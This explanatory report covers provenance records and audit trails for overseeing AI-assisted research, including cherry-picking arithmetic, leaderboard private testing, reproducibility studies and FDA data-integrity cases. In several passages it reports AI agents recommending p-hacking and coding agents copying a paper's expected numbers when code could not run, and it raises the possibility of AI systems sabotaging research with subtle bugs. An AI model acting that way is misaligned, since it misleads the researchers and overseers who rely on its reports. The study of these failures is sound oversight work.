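# Provenance records for AI-assisted research as an oversight tool

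## What a provenance record is and what an overseer needs from it

A provenance record describes the inputs, steps and outputs that led to a research result, and who or what carried out each step. These records matter more now that AI systems write much of the code, run many of the experiments and draft many of the papers, because overseers, the people who must judge a result, have often watched none of the work. An overseer may be a journal reviewer, a regulator, a safety team at an AI company or an outside auditor.

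Suppose a researcher has exam marks for several thousand pupils, some of whom took part in a tutoring scheme, and asks an AI agent (a language model that can write and run code on its own) whether the scheme worked. The agent runs 20 analyses. It tries maths marks, then reading marks; it drops pupils who joined the school late; it adds family income as a control, then removes it. Nineteen analyses show no statistically significant effect. The paper reports only the other one, which uses reading marks without the late joiners and gives a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur only 3% of the time if the scheme had no effect.

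A reader of the paper gets accurate data, method, code and p-value, but cannot see that 19 other analyses exist. The reader also cannot tell whether the researcher or the agent left out the late joiners, or whether they did so before or after seeing how it changed the result. Each of the 20 analyses is a candidate, an output that the paper could have reported. The choice among them is the selection step, and the attempt count is 20. Publishing the favourable candidate without disclosing the others is selective reporting, commonly called cherry-picking.

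AI agents sometimes recommend p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant, for example by removing readings from unfavourable days. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that did this in a number of sessions while helping staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. An analyst's time used to limit how many variations of an analysis anyone tried, but an agent returns each new one in seconds. When a language model also does the measuring, for example by labelling texts, there are even more settings to adjust. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher who rewords the prompt, changes the output format and reruns until one configuration gives significance. Reading the finished report carefully is a weak defence. In *The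 Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), 78% of agents' reports passed review by a majority of human experts, although the reports reached opposing conclusions.

### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for provenance in April 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build it from three types of thing. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a data file or a chart. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and it can be a person, an organisation or a piece of running software. (PROV's "agent" is therefore wider than the "agent" in "AI agent", though an AI agent can be one.)

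Relations link entities, activities and agents, and all of them describe what has already happened. Suppose the published analysis in the tutoring study was the fourteenth. Analysis 14 is an activity that used two entities, the file of marks and a script, and generated a third, a table of results. The AI agent bears responsibility for the analysis and acted on behalf of the researcher. The paper is also an entity, and it derives from the table. If the researcher wrote down beforehand which analysis to run, that document is a plan in PROV's terms, and the record can link it to the agent's part in the activity.

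An overseer who starts at the paper and follows these relations backwards reaches table 14, then the script, then the marks. The overseer never reaches the other 19 tables, because the paper does not derive from them. Moreau and Missier give a similar example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. This is sensible for tracing where a picture came from, but an overseer trying to catch cherry-picking also needs to see the unused tables, because they are the evidence of it.

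PROV can represent the missing selection step as an activity that used all 20 tables and generated a decision to publish the fourteenth. But PROV does not require anyone to record that step, so a valid record of the tutoring study could leave out the other 19 tables.

A record that includes every table may still not tell an overseer enough. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that knowing task B followed task A does not explain why B ran instead of C. Where a model's output decides which branch a workflow takes, Alnasir says the record should include at least the model version, the input state, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. For the tutoring study, that means recording the rule used to choose analysis 14.

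### Re-running a result and auditing it

*PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) lists reproducing a result and checking that its production met given requirements as separate uses of provenance. People often confuse the two. Reproducing a result means running the same code on the same data to see whether the same number comes out, while auditing it means checking whether an overseer should accept the process that led to the number. The tutoring paper passes the first test, because anyone who runs script 14 gets 0.03.

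Current practice supports re-running better than auditing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 runnable systems that automate some part of research. Their makers release code for 83% of the systems, but release random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or traces of what the system did for only 38%. The 38% figure probably makes auditing look better supported than it is, because a seed helps someone repeat a run but reveals nothing about the runs before it. Two coders also recorded whether the makers disclosed how they selected their results, and agreed on this less often than on which files were public.

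### The arithmetic of selection

How much can an undisclosed search distort a result? Suppose the tutoring scheme has no effect at all. A single test at the 0.05 level then comes out non-significant with probability 0.95. If N tests are independent, all of them come out non-significant with probability 0.95^N, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^N

For N = 20 this is 64%. An overseer who knows only that one analysis reached 0.03 would put the false-positive risk at 5%.

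The second formula concerns scores, such as the accuracy of a trained model. Suppose N runs are equally good and differ only by normally distributed noise. The best of them still lands above their common mean, by an average, in standard deviations, of

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

taken over the whole real line, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. (The factor N counts which run is the best, φ gives its score, and Φ^(N−1) is the probability that all the others fall below it.) For N = 20 the integral is about 1.87.

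| Attempts (N) | Chance of at least one false positive | Average lead of the best run, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

Both formulas assume that the candidates are independent, which they rarely are in practice. Twenty analyses of the same pupils share most of their data, and 20 versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the best run's lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it halves at ρ = 0.75. Overlap usually lowers the false-positive figure as well. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts, is cruder but holds under any degree of overlap. With 20 attempts the threshold becomes 0.0025, and a p-value of 0.03 is far above it.

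The overseer can apply none of this without knowing N. (A correction that goes beyond counting, in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), replays the agent on parts of the data.)

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of an undisclosed number of attempts comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public ranking of AI models. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores, allowing for the strength of each opponent. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that some companies tested many unreleased variants in private and published the score of only one.

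Meta had the most private variants, with 27 on the main board shortly before it released Llama 4 and 16 more on the board for vision models. Google had 10. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name the company with 27 variants, which made one model public, in second place.

To measure the gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of submitting more variants, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary box and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text.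 The two figures cannot both be right, because more attempts never lower the expected maximum score.

LMArena, the operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the simulation's variance was chosen arbitrarily and that the scores of the identical copies differ only within their error margins. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It adds that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any provider test as many variants as capacity permits, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

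The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about the size of the noise. Dividing LMArena's 11 points by 2.25, the table's figure for 50 attempts, gives noise of about 5 points per score. The identical copies had error margins of roughly 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the noise is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 20 points by luck. So the 100-point figure looks far too high for luck alone, and the operator's "minimal" looks too low for a model with few votes. The overlapping error margins don't support the operator's claim either, because choosing the best of 27 scores favours copies that were scored too high, even if the errors are within those margins. LMArena is right that when variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but we can't tell how much from the published scores.

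Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and they disclose this. In June 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's evaluation service, which it sells to AI labs and other businesses, had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores, so that every private result would become public, and to publish a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena did neither. Its main change, dated 18 September 2025 in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, was to tag anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until they receive enough new votes after release. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, providers can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately,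 and they don't have to publish how many they tried.

The tag is a better remedy than it may seem, because fresh votes are unaffected by the earlier luck. With enough of them, the released model's score settles at its proper level, and nobody needs the attempt count to correct it. Launch-day readers still lack that protection, and fresh votes do not show whether a company used its private tests to tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters. The problem is worse for the tutoring study, because its data are fixed and testing the finding on new data would mean tutoring another few thousand pupils.

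This bias can also arise without hidden variants. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that ranking alone inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, by 0.9 percentage points. Two of the 173 models they studied tied for that score, at 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could estimate the correction only because the scores of all 173 models are public.

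When a provider privately tests a family of related variants, knowing how many it tried would not be enough to judge its leaderboard claim. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants call for the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They want leaderboards to request both the count and a record of how the provider fixed the set of candidates before seeing any benchmark results.

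### Four kinds of manipulation

Selective reporting is one of the things an overseer might look for. Every reported step is genuine, but the report misleads by what it omits. This can happen without bad intent, for example when an agent tends to produce the results a researcher wants and the researcher never asks how many analyses it ran.

Fabrication is inventing data, runs or results. In PROV's terms, the report contains an entity that no activity of the stated kind generated, such as a table of measurements from an experiment that was never run. An overseer can check whether the record contains the activity, but the check is only useful if the fabricator did not also write the record.

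Leaving out human help gives a false account of who did the work. A company might announce that its model proved a theorem alone when a mathematician had supplied the key idea or picked the one good attempt out of hundreds. The theorem would still be true, but the company would have overstated the model's ability and undermined any safety decision based on that claim.

A person or an AI system may deliberately sabotage research, for instance by planting a subtle bug or quietly weakening the method under comparison. Even a complete and accurate provenance record may not expose the sabotage, because the harmful step looks like an ordinary mistake. An overseer has to understand the work well enough to recognise it.

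Mislabelling can fall between these. Meta's entry on Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. The votes were real, but they were for a different model from the one Meta had released for download.

### Three properties of a useful record

A provenance record is complete if it includes everything relevant that happened. Selective reporting makes it incomplete, and so does undisclosed human help given by telephone or in a conversation that no software captures. Completeness is hard to verify from the record alone, because a record that omits 19 analyses can look just as tidy as the record of a study that ran only one.

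A record is tamper-evident if later changes to it can be detected. Without this property, someone can delete the 19 failures before an audit, or add a plan backdated to before the analysis, undetected. PROV lets people bundle statements and record the bundle's own provenance, including who wrote it and when. That helps with attribution, but a dishonest author can rewrite the bundle along with everything else. Tamper evidence does not help with a record that was false or incomplete when first written.

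The last property is that the record contains enough to judge how the reported result was selected. For the tutoring study, an overseer would want all 20 results, the rule used to pick one of them, when someone set that rule, and whether the agent or the researcher applied it. The number of attempts is not enough, because "We ran 20 analyses" could describe either an honest plan that named the fourteenth in advance or a search that stopped at the first p-value below 0.05.

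## Notebooks, workflow systems and electronic lab records in computational science

Computational scientists were building provenance tools long before AI agents could do the work for them. They mostly wanted to know which data and code produced a result, and to be able to rerun the code on the same data. The tools do this well for people who use them. Some also keep the unpublished results an overseer needs to catch cherry-picking, but this helps only if the researcher did all the work inside the tool and hands over everything it stored.

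### Workflow engines

A workflow engine runs a chain of computing tasks for a researcher. It sends each task to a computer, waits for the output and passes it to the next task. Because every task goes through the engine, it can log each step without relying on anyone to take notes.

AiiDA, a workflow engine that grew out of computational materials science, records provenance automatically. As Huber, Zoupanos and colleagues (2020) explain in *AiiDA 1.0, a scalable computational infrastructure for automated reproducible workflows*, the researcher adds one line above an ordinary Python function. Whenever that function runs, AiiDA stores its inputs, its outputs and the run itself as linked nodes in a graph. Suppose a workflow receives 2, 3 and 4 and computes (2 + 3) × 4. Its first calculation takes 2 and 3 and creates 5, and its second takes 5 and 4 and creates 20. The graph then holds the five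 numbers, the two calculations and the workflow that called them, so anyone can follow the links from 20 back to the original inputs.

In AiiDA, calculations create new data, while workflows determine which calculations run and can return only data that already exist. This lets Huber and colleagues separate how a number was produced from why, but by "why" they mean only which workflow called the calculation. For the tutoring study, the record would show that a workflow for reading marks called analysis 14, but not why the researcher put that analysis in the paper.

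The graph is more useful against cherry-picking when an overseer searches it forwards. AiiDA lets users search the whole graph, so an overseer can start at the file of pupils' marks and should find every analysis that used it, including the 19 that a backward search misses. This works only if the researcher ran all 20 analyses through AiiDA and the overseer gets the whole database, including the branches left out of the paper.

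Workflow engines depend on software they don't control. *Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) lists databases, web services and parallel computing platforms among these underlying systems, and points out that an engine can log failures and retries only if these systems report them. A full record can also take up more space than the input and output data combined, which is a reason to log less.

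### Tracing a program as it runs

A lot of research code runs outside workflow engines, as short scripts that someone edits and reruns until the analysis or the plot looks right. Two older tools, noWorkflow and ReproZip, can record what such a script does without changes to the script.

noWorkflow handles Python. The user types a command beginning with `now run` in place of the usual one. The tool analyses the code, runs it, and uses Python's profiling functions (which developers normally use to find slow parts of a program) to log the sequence of function calls. *YesWorkflow* (2015) presents this as a way to get an automatic record of what ran without adopting a new system. *YesWorkflow*'s own tool does a complementary job, which is to turn a researcher's comments in a script into a diagram of the planned steps.

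noWorkflow also stores repeated runs of a script as "trials" and can display the differences between them, as *Facilitating the sharing of electrophysiology data analysis results through in-depth provenance capture* (2023) describes. If the tutoring agent had run its scripts through noWorkflow, an overseer with the full database could have counted 20 trials and seen the agent drop the late joiners.

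ReproZip traces system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. It uses these to identify the files the program used and bundles them so that someone can repeat the run on another computer. The bundle includes libraries and settings that a researcher might forget to list. However, ReproZip records one run at a time, and a list of opened files does not show which other runs there were.

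VisTrails, a visual workflow tool, came closer to what an overseer needs. It saves every change a user makes to a workflow. *The ALPS project release 2.0* (2011), a paper on physics simulation software, describes how VisTrails displays the whole exploration as a tree, where each point is a version of the workflow that generated a plot. Abandoned versions stay visible as side branches, so the idea of keeping discarded attempts dates back to at least 2011. The same paper concedes that software cannot automatically document important decisions, so people have to record them in notes.

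### From a figure back to its data

Someone still has to send the record to the overseer in a usable form. RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) is a format for packaging files with a machine-readable description of what they are and how they relate. It does not capture records itself, so another tool has to supply the contents.

yProv4DV is a Python library that records how a chart was made (Padovani and Fiore, 2026). The researcher adds two lines to a plotting script. The library then records which files the script opens, and compares the working folder before and after the run to find new files. It copies the inputs, outputs and source code into an RO-Crate and can describe the links between them in PROV's vocabulary. In tests, this added 1.5 to 1.8 seconds to each run.

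In their example, the record links a chart called `example.png` to the run that generated it. The record of the run includes the exact command, the start and end times, and the identifier of the code version in Git, a system for tracking changes to code. The run used a data file called `results.csv`, two scripts, and a list of the installed Python packages. With these, a reader can see which numbers the chart plots and redraw it after installing the packages and adjusting some file paths.

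The provenance record goes back only as far as `results.csv`. If someone had deleted inconvenient rows before saving that file, the package would contain only the shortened version. By default the library leaves out files larger than 50 megabytes, and the researcher can tell it to ignore any other file. Each run produces its own package, so a researcher who draws 20 charts ends up with 20 packages and can share just one.

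### How much published code still runs

There is much better evidence on whether outsiders can rerun published code than on whether provenance tools help anyone. The largest study of rerunning biomedical code is *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024). A Jupyter notebook combines code, text and the code's output in one document, and many researchers publish one alongside a paper so that others can repeat the analysis.

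Samuel and Mietchen searched PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, in March 2023 and found 27,271 notebooks linked to 3,467 publications. For 15,817 notebooks written in Python, the authors had listed the software packages the code needed. A program tried to install those packages and run each notebook from scratch. The packages installed for 10,388 notebooks. Of these, 1,203 ran without error, and 879 gave the same results as the original.

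That is a success rate of 8.5%, or 5.6% of all the notebooks they tried. But 73% of the notebooks that ran to the end matched the original results, so most failures came before there were results to compare. Missing or unusable packages stopped 6,588 notebooks. Another 1,249 failed because they could not find or read a file, often because their authors hadn't published the data or had used a path that existed only on their own computer.

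An earlier study of R, a language popular in statistics, had found much the same. Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, took 2,109 sets of research materials published between 2010 and July 2020 on Harvard Dataverse, a research data archive, and ran their R files with three versions of R. About half the files ran out of time, so the researchers excluded them. Only 25% of the rest worked. Automatic fixes, such as removing paths specific to one computer, raised this to 40%. (The abstract gives the failure rate after the fixes as 56%, but the results table implies 60%.)

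Both studies describe research from before AI agents were in common use, so they are best read as history. Newer studies have not found much improvement. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) tested social science and psychology projects from the Open Science Framework, another archive. They wrote software that inferred each project's required packages from its code and built a matching environment, and about a quarter of the scripts ran.

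Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, manually tried to run 19 notebooks from papers that *Nature* published in 2024. They spent up to an hour on each, reading the instructions and looking for missing files. Two notebooks worked fully, and eleven failed because the data were missing, even though *Nature* requires a statement on code availability when custom code is central to a paper. The sample is small, but the papers were prestigious and the testers made a real effort.

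In a follow-up to the biomedical study, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, reran 443 of the notebooks in containers, which are isolated environments that hold a program together with the software it needs. This solved the installation problem for 64 of 96 repositories, the online folders that hold the code. Most notebooks then failed for other reasons. Only 59 ran without error. (The paper also reports a 71.5% success rate for notebooks whose authors supplied no package list, which doesn't fit that count.)

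| Study | What it reran | Ran without error | Matched the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trisovic and colleagues | 3,830 R files, before fixes | 952 (25%) | Checked for only three datasets |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 biomedical notebooks | 1,203 (12%) | 879 (8%) |
| Saju and colleagues | 460 R scripts | 119 (26%) | Not checked |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 notebooks from *Nature* papers | 2 (11%) | 2 (11%) |
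| Samuel and colleagues | 443 biomedical notebooks | 59 (13%) | 15 (3%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies differ in how they chose code and how much effort went into repairing it. The studies mostly measure the effects of having no record of the software environment. They provide little evidence on whether capture tools work, because hardly anyone had used one. Trisovic and colleagues looked for R's provenance libraries and found no use of them. Of the 264 projects that Saju and colleagues could still retrieve, 261 had no file listing the software they depended on.

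AI agents are making this problem easier to repair after the fact. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of the answers right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code fixed missing packages and broken file paths in every case without help. The researchers had already run the code three times by hand and kept only tasks that gave identical results, apart from ten that were impossible because data or code was missing. The 93.4% therefore applies to code known to work and doesn't measure how much published code would pass.

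When the agents also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on the ten impossible tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's to 90%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. An overseer who uses an agent to check a result should therefore withhold the reported result from the agent.

Like script 14 in the tutoring study, any of the 879 matching notebooks could contain the best of 20 analyses and still match.

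### What an overseer gains from capture

A provenance record shows the overseer which file and which version of the code produced a number. It can also show which results a correction affects. If someone fixes a bug in a script, the overseer can follow the record's links from that script to every figure it produced before the fix.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research assistant that automatically checks whether cited files have changed. It computes a short code from the contents of each file, and the code changes whenever the contents do. If the assistant's notes cite a figure that someone later regenerates, the software marks the citation as stale, so readers know that the text may describe an older version. This would catch an honest mistake that ordinary review could easily miss.

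Neither the tool papers nor the re-execution studies measured whether a provenance record helps anyone detect a wrong or selectively reported result. The closest evidence comes from a study of people who want to reuse code. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) compared three ways of supplying methods from computational social science. Success rose from 72.2% in the first condition to 90% in the third, which provided a ready-made computing environment, but the differences were not statistically significant. The number of errors fell more sharply, from 65 to 8. An auditor would also need explanations and a reference output to compare against, and the ready-made environment could not make up for the lack of either.

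Trisovic and colleagues found that code was most likely to run when it came from journals with the strictest policies, such as the *American Journal of Political Science*, which verifies before publication that the materials produce the reported results. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that records improve when somebody checks them.

### Runs and reasons that never reach the record

A Jupyter notebook keeps only the latest version of each cell (a block of code that the user runs as a unit), so it doesn't record the full history of an analysis. If a researcher runs a regression, dislikes the result, edits the cell and runs it again, the new result replaces the first.

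Jupyter numbers each execution within a session, so a high count suggests that some runs were lost. The highest count Samuel and Mietchen found was 4,173, while no notebook in their collection had more than 987 code cells. At least 3,186 executions of that notebook therefore left no output behind. Many were probably trivial reruns of the same code, but an overseer has no way to know which ones were.

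Users can also run cells out of order, so a notebook read from top to bottom may not describe what happened. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that a team tried different cell orders for notebooks from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and raised the reproducibility rate from 4.90% to 15.04%.

Better Git habits would save many of the lost versions, but Padovani and Fiore point out that plotting scripts are often so small that researchers change them repeatedly without saving each version. Tools that record scripts also won't record that someone edited the data in a spreadsheet first, or asked a chatbot in a browser which pupils to exclude.

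Notebooks record reasons even less often than they record runs. They allow text between blocks of code, and Jupyter's designers hoped that scientists would use it to tell the story of an analysis. Kashiwa and colleagues classified the text in their sample of 19 notebooks and found that nearly half of it was headings. Fewer than 10% of the text cells discussed reasoning. In the larger collection from which they drew the sample, 29% of notebooks had no text cells.

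### A laboratory notebook shared by people and AI agents

An electronic laboratory notebook is a database in which researchers store samples, measurements and results. In *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, Penkov and Shen (2026) report what happened when AI agents began writing in one alongside people. They audited seven months of everyday use, from March to October 2026, in a single materials laboratory. The account is fairly unflattering, although Penkov works in the laboratory and owns the company that develops the notebook, APS ELN.

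Seven people and several AI agents made 7,710 entries and changes in that time. The agents and other language-model software made 26% of them, and typically wrote an entry every one or two seconds, compared with every 9 to 23 seconds for people. Penkov and Shen then traced eight studies from the physical sample to the stored numbers.

In the six studies that people had recorded, the notebook usually linked samples to their measurement files. It did not link the files to the reported numbers, because people had typed those by hand. Penkov and Shen compared 26 of these numbers with what the notebook's own software read from the attached files. Thirteen agreed, four differed, and nine had no value to compare against. In one study, someone had entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, while the file gave 8.97. The file or the software might have changed, or the researcher might have included different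 measurements, but the record did not show which. Another entry gave a coating's thickness as 319.4 metres.

The two studies recorded by AI software had the opposite problem. In their written notes, the agents named the source file for every number they reported, and the numbers that Penkov and Shen spot-checked were correct. But the agents put none of the results in the notebook's table of values, where software could have searched and checked them.

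Several of the eight studies also involved a choice between analyses. To measure layers a few nanometres thick, the laboratory reflects X-rays off a coating and adjusts a model of the layers until its predictions fit the measured curve. More than one fit may look acceptable, and each can give different thicknesses, so somebody has to pick one, and an overseer wants to see that choice. In one study recorded by people, the notebook held two fits, one labelled with the code of a different specimen, and there was no record of which one the researchers had accepted.

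Only one of the eight studies kept a record of why one fit was accepted over the others. In that study, a program had written the reason as free text while turning an agent's session logs into notebook entries. A person who found the entry could read the explanation, but nobody could search the notebook for all accepted fits and list those that lacked a reason. The audit checked the agents' numbers against the files, which is easier than checking whether a stated reason was the real one. Penkov and Shen note that workflow engines such as Pegasus share this weakness, since they log what ran but rarely keep people's reasons in a structured form.

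Penkov and Shen redesigned the notebook so that each number can be stored with its source file, the version of the software that read it, and any selection the user made by hand. A "drift check" then repeats the extraction and flags any number that has changed. In two new studies, agents stored 46 numbers this way, and all of them passed the check. These were short demonstrations, and the agents had instructions to take every number from a file or a built-in formula, so they don't show how well the system would work over months of ordinary use.

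The redesign fixes the link from file to number but does not solve most of the selection problem. It still has no dedicated field for recording which analysis the researchers accepted, or why. When someone replaces a number, the log keeps the time of the change but not the old number, so earlier attempts can still be lost.

The drift check would not catch a badly chosen analysis either. In one demonstration, the measured thickness of a coating depended on where the user placed two rectangles on a map of its surface. The software's standard placement gave 358 and 316 nanometres for two measurements, while other placements gave values from 230 to 770. The check repeats whichever placement is in the record, so if a researcher had moved the rectangles until they gave 770, that result would also have passed.

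## Audit trails in drug-testing laboratories

Computational scientists can usually choose whether to keep a provenance record, but since 1978 US rules have required drug manufacturers to keep complete data from the tests on each batch of medicine, including tests the batch failed. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visit laboratories to look for missing results.

Before a company sells a batch, its laboratory tests samples against a specification, which sets limits on things like the amount of active ingredient and the level of impurities. Suppose a tablet must contain 95% to 105% of the dose on its label. An analyst runs three tests and gets 94.1%, 94.7% and then 95.3%. The analyst files only the third result, and the batch goes on sale. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) prohibits this practice, known as "testing into compliance". (CGMP is current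 good manufacturing practice, the rules for making drugs.) If a batch is close to the limit, repeated tests will eventually produce a pass through measurement error, just as 20 analyses of a useless tutoring scheme will probably produce at least one significant result.

Retesting is sometimes legitimate. If the analyst spilled some of the sample or the instrument was faulty, the first result is worthless. But an analyst who wants a sample to pass can always claim that the instrument was faulty. The rules therefore let a laboratory set a result aside for a good reason but require it to keep the result.

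### The duty to keep failed results

Section 211.194 of the US drug rules requires laboratory records to include "complete data derived from all tests" needed to show that a drug meets its specification. Section 211.192, also in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), requires a company to investigate any batch that fails, even one it has already shipped, and to check other batches that may have the same fault. A note in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) dates section 211.194 to September 1978, when laboratories worked mostly on paper.

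Part 11 of the same title of the code governs how companies keep electronic records and use electronic signatures, while section 211.194 and similar rules determine which records they must have. FDA rarely cites Part 11 in warning letters, its public notices of violations. According to Rx-360's *Data Governance and Data Integrity Warning Letters 2017* (2018), this is because almost all the failures breach the underlying record-keeping rules.

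The 2018 guidance, which is not itself binding, explains how FDA applies these binding rules to computers. FDA defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets someone reconstruct how a file was created, changed or deleted. A company may disregard a failed result only with a documented scientific justification. Even then, the failed result stays in the batch record with that justification, and both must go to the quality unit, the staff who decide whether to release the batch.

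Many drug tests use chromatography. The instrument draws a small amount of dissolved sample, called an injection, from a vial, separates it into its components and plots a peak for each one. The size of the peak shows how much of that component is present. The software that runs the instrument can log every injection, much as a workflow engine logs every task. The FDA expects the laboratory to save the data after each injection rather than at the end of a set, and to keep a record of aborted injections.

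An analyst can also select a result without a second injection, by moving the baseline from which the software measures a peak. This makes the peak look larger or smaller, so FDA requires laboratories to keep every reprocessed result as well as the final one. For the same reason, a printout of the last version can't replace the electronic file.

European rules currently require less. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), the part of the EU's manufacturing guide that covers computers, tells companies only to consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. In July 2025 regulators published a much stricter draft. Under the text from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, the audit trail would stay on and locked, and no user could edit it. Anyone who changed a value would have to give a reason, and the software would keep both the old value and the new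 one. Someone not directly involved in the work would review the trail, normally before the company released the batch.

The revision has taken a while. The draft runs to 19 pages, up from five, according to NSF's *Revised EU PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI*. It attracted about 2,900 comments, which regulators were still reviewing when Paris (2026) reported on their progress in April in *European GMP Regulations*. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the target date as the last quarter of 2026. On 25 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress.

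### Trial injections at Ava

FDA's *Ava Inc* (2026) is a warning letter to a drug manufacturer in Willowbrook, Illinois, that FDA inspected in October 2025. FDA blacked out most of the test values in the published letter, but the order of events is clear.

In Ava's laboratory, the instruments drew samples from vials at numbered locations. On a gas chromatograph, the investigators found chromatograms (plots of peaks) from one vial location, which an analyst said was for "trial injections". One set came from a solution for use on the skin that Ava had sampled during production. The first trial injection gave a result above the upper limit. The analyst made a second trial injection, then repeated the test and got a result within the limits. Ava reported only the last result.

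An analyst has to prepare a sample before injecting it, so each chromatogram on the instrument should match a preparation in the laboratory notebook. The notebook had no record of anyone preparing the samples that failed, and nobody had investigated the failures, so someone who read only the official records would have seen a test that passed.

A laboratory can report results selectively even when no test fails. On another instrument, a trial injection of a skin solution gave an impurity level within the limit. The analyst repeated the injection from another vial location and got a lower level, which Ava reported. The solution passed on either result, but the reported one made it look purer than the two together would have.

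Ava replied that its staff used trial injections to check that the instruments were ready. Laboratories do need to check this, and Ava's written procedure for gas chromatography required a trial injection "only for information purposes". FDA rejected the explanation, partly because Ava generally reported trial injections that passed and disregarded those with worse results. Under the 2018 guidance, laboratories can avoid this problem by checking the instrument with a standard solution or, if they must use a real sample, a well-characterised one from a different batch.

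The investigators also found a gap in the audit trail of an infrared spectrometer at Ava, a machine that identifies substances by the light they absorb. The trail showed no activity from 23 to 30 September 2025, but the daily usage log and other testing records showed drug tests on the machine in that period. An analyst said the system often crashed, which might be an innocent explanation. The investigators could spot the gap only because the laboratory kept a separate log.

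FDA told Ava to commission an independent review of every trial injection from the previous five years. The review had to compare the initial results with those Ava had used to release each batch, and identify which affected batches were still on the market.

### A failed batch at Shimoga Chemicals

A batch from an Indian manufacturer reached American customers despite a failed test. FDA's *Shimoga Chemicals* (2026) concerns this company, which made the fertility drug clomiphene citrate and supplied it for US pharmacies to make into medicines. FDA inspected its plant in January 2026.

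The company's electronic data included an injection from batch CC/005/24-25 with an out-of-specification assay (the measured amount of active ingredient). The batch record contained only a different injection, with a different result. The company had no procedure for reviewing electronic data, so the quality unit never looked at them and released the batch based on the batch record.

This comparison is simpler than the one at Ava. The investigators compared the instrument's list of injections for the batch with the list of results in the batch record, and one list was longer. The quality unit could have done the same before the batch left the plant.

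Shimoga had also documented no investigations of failed results for at least two years, although the inspectors identified several events that should have triggered one. The company admitted to undocumented trial injections and discarded printouts. It recalled the drug in May 2026, and in June FDA put all the company's products on an import alert, which lets officials stop them at the US border.

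### Missing, deleted and unreliable logs

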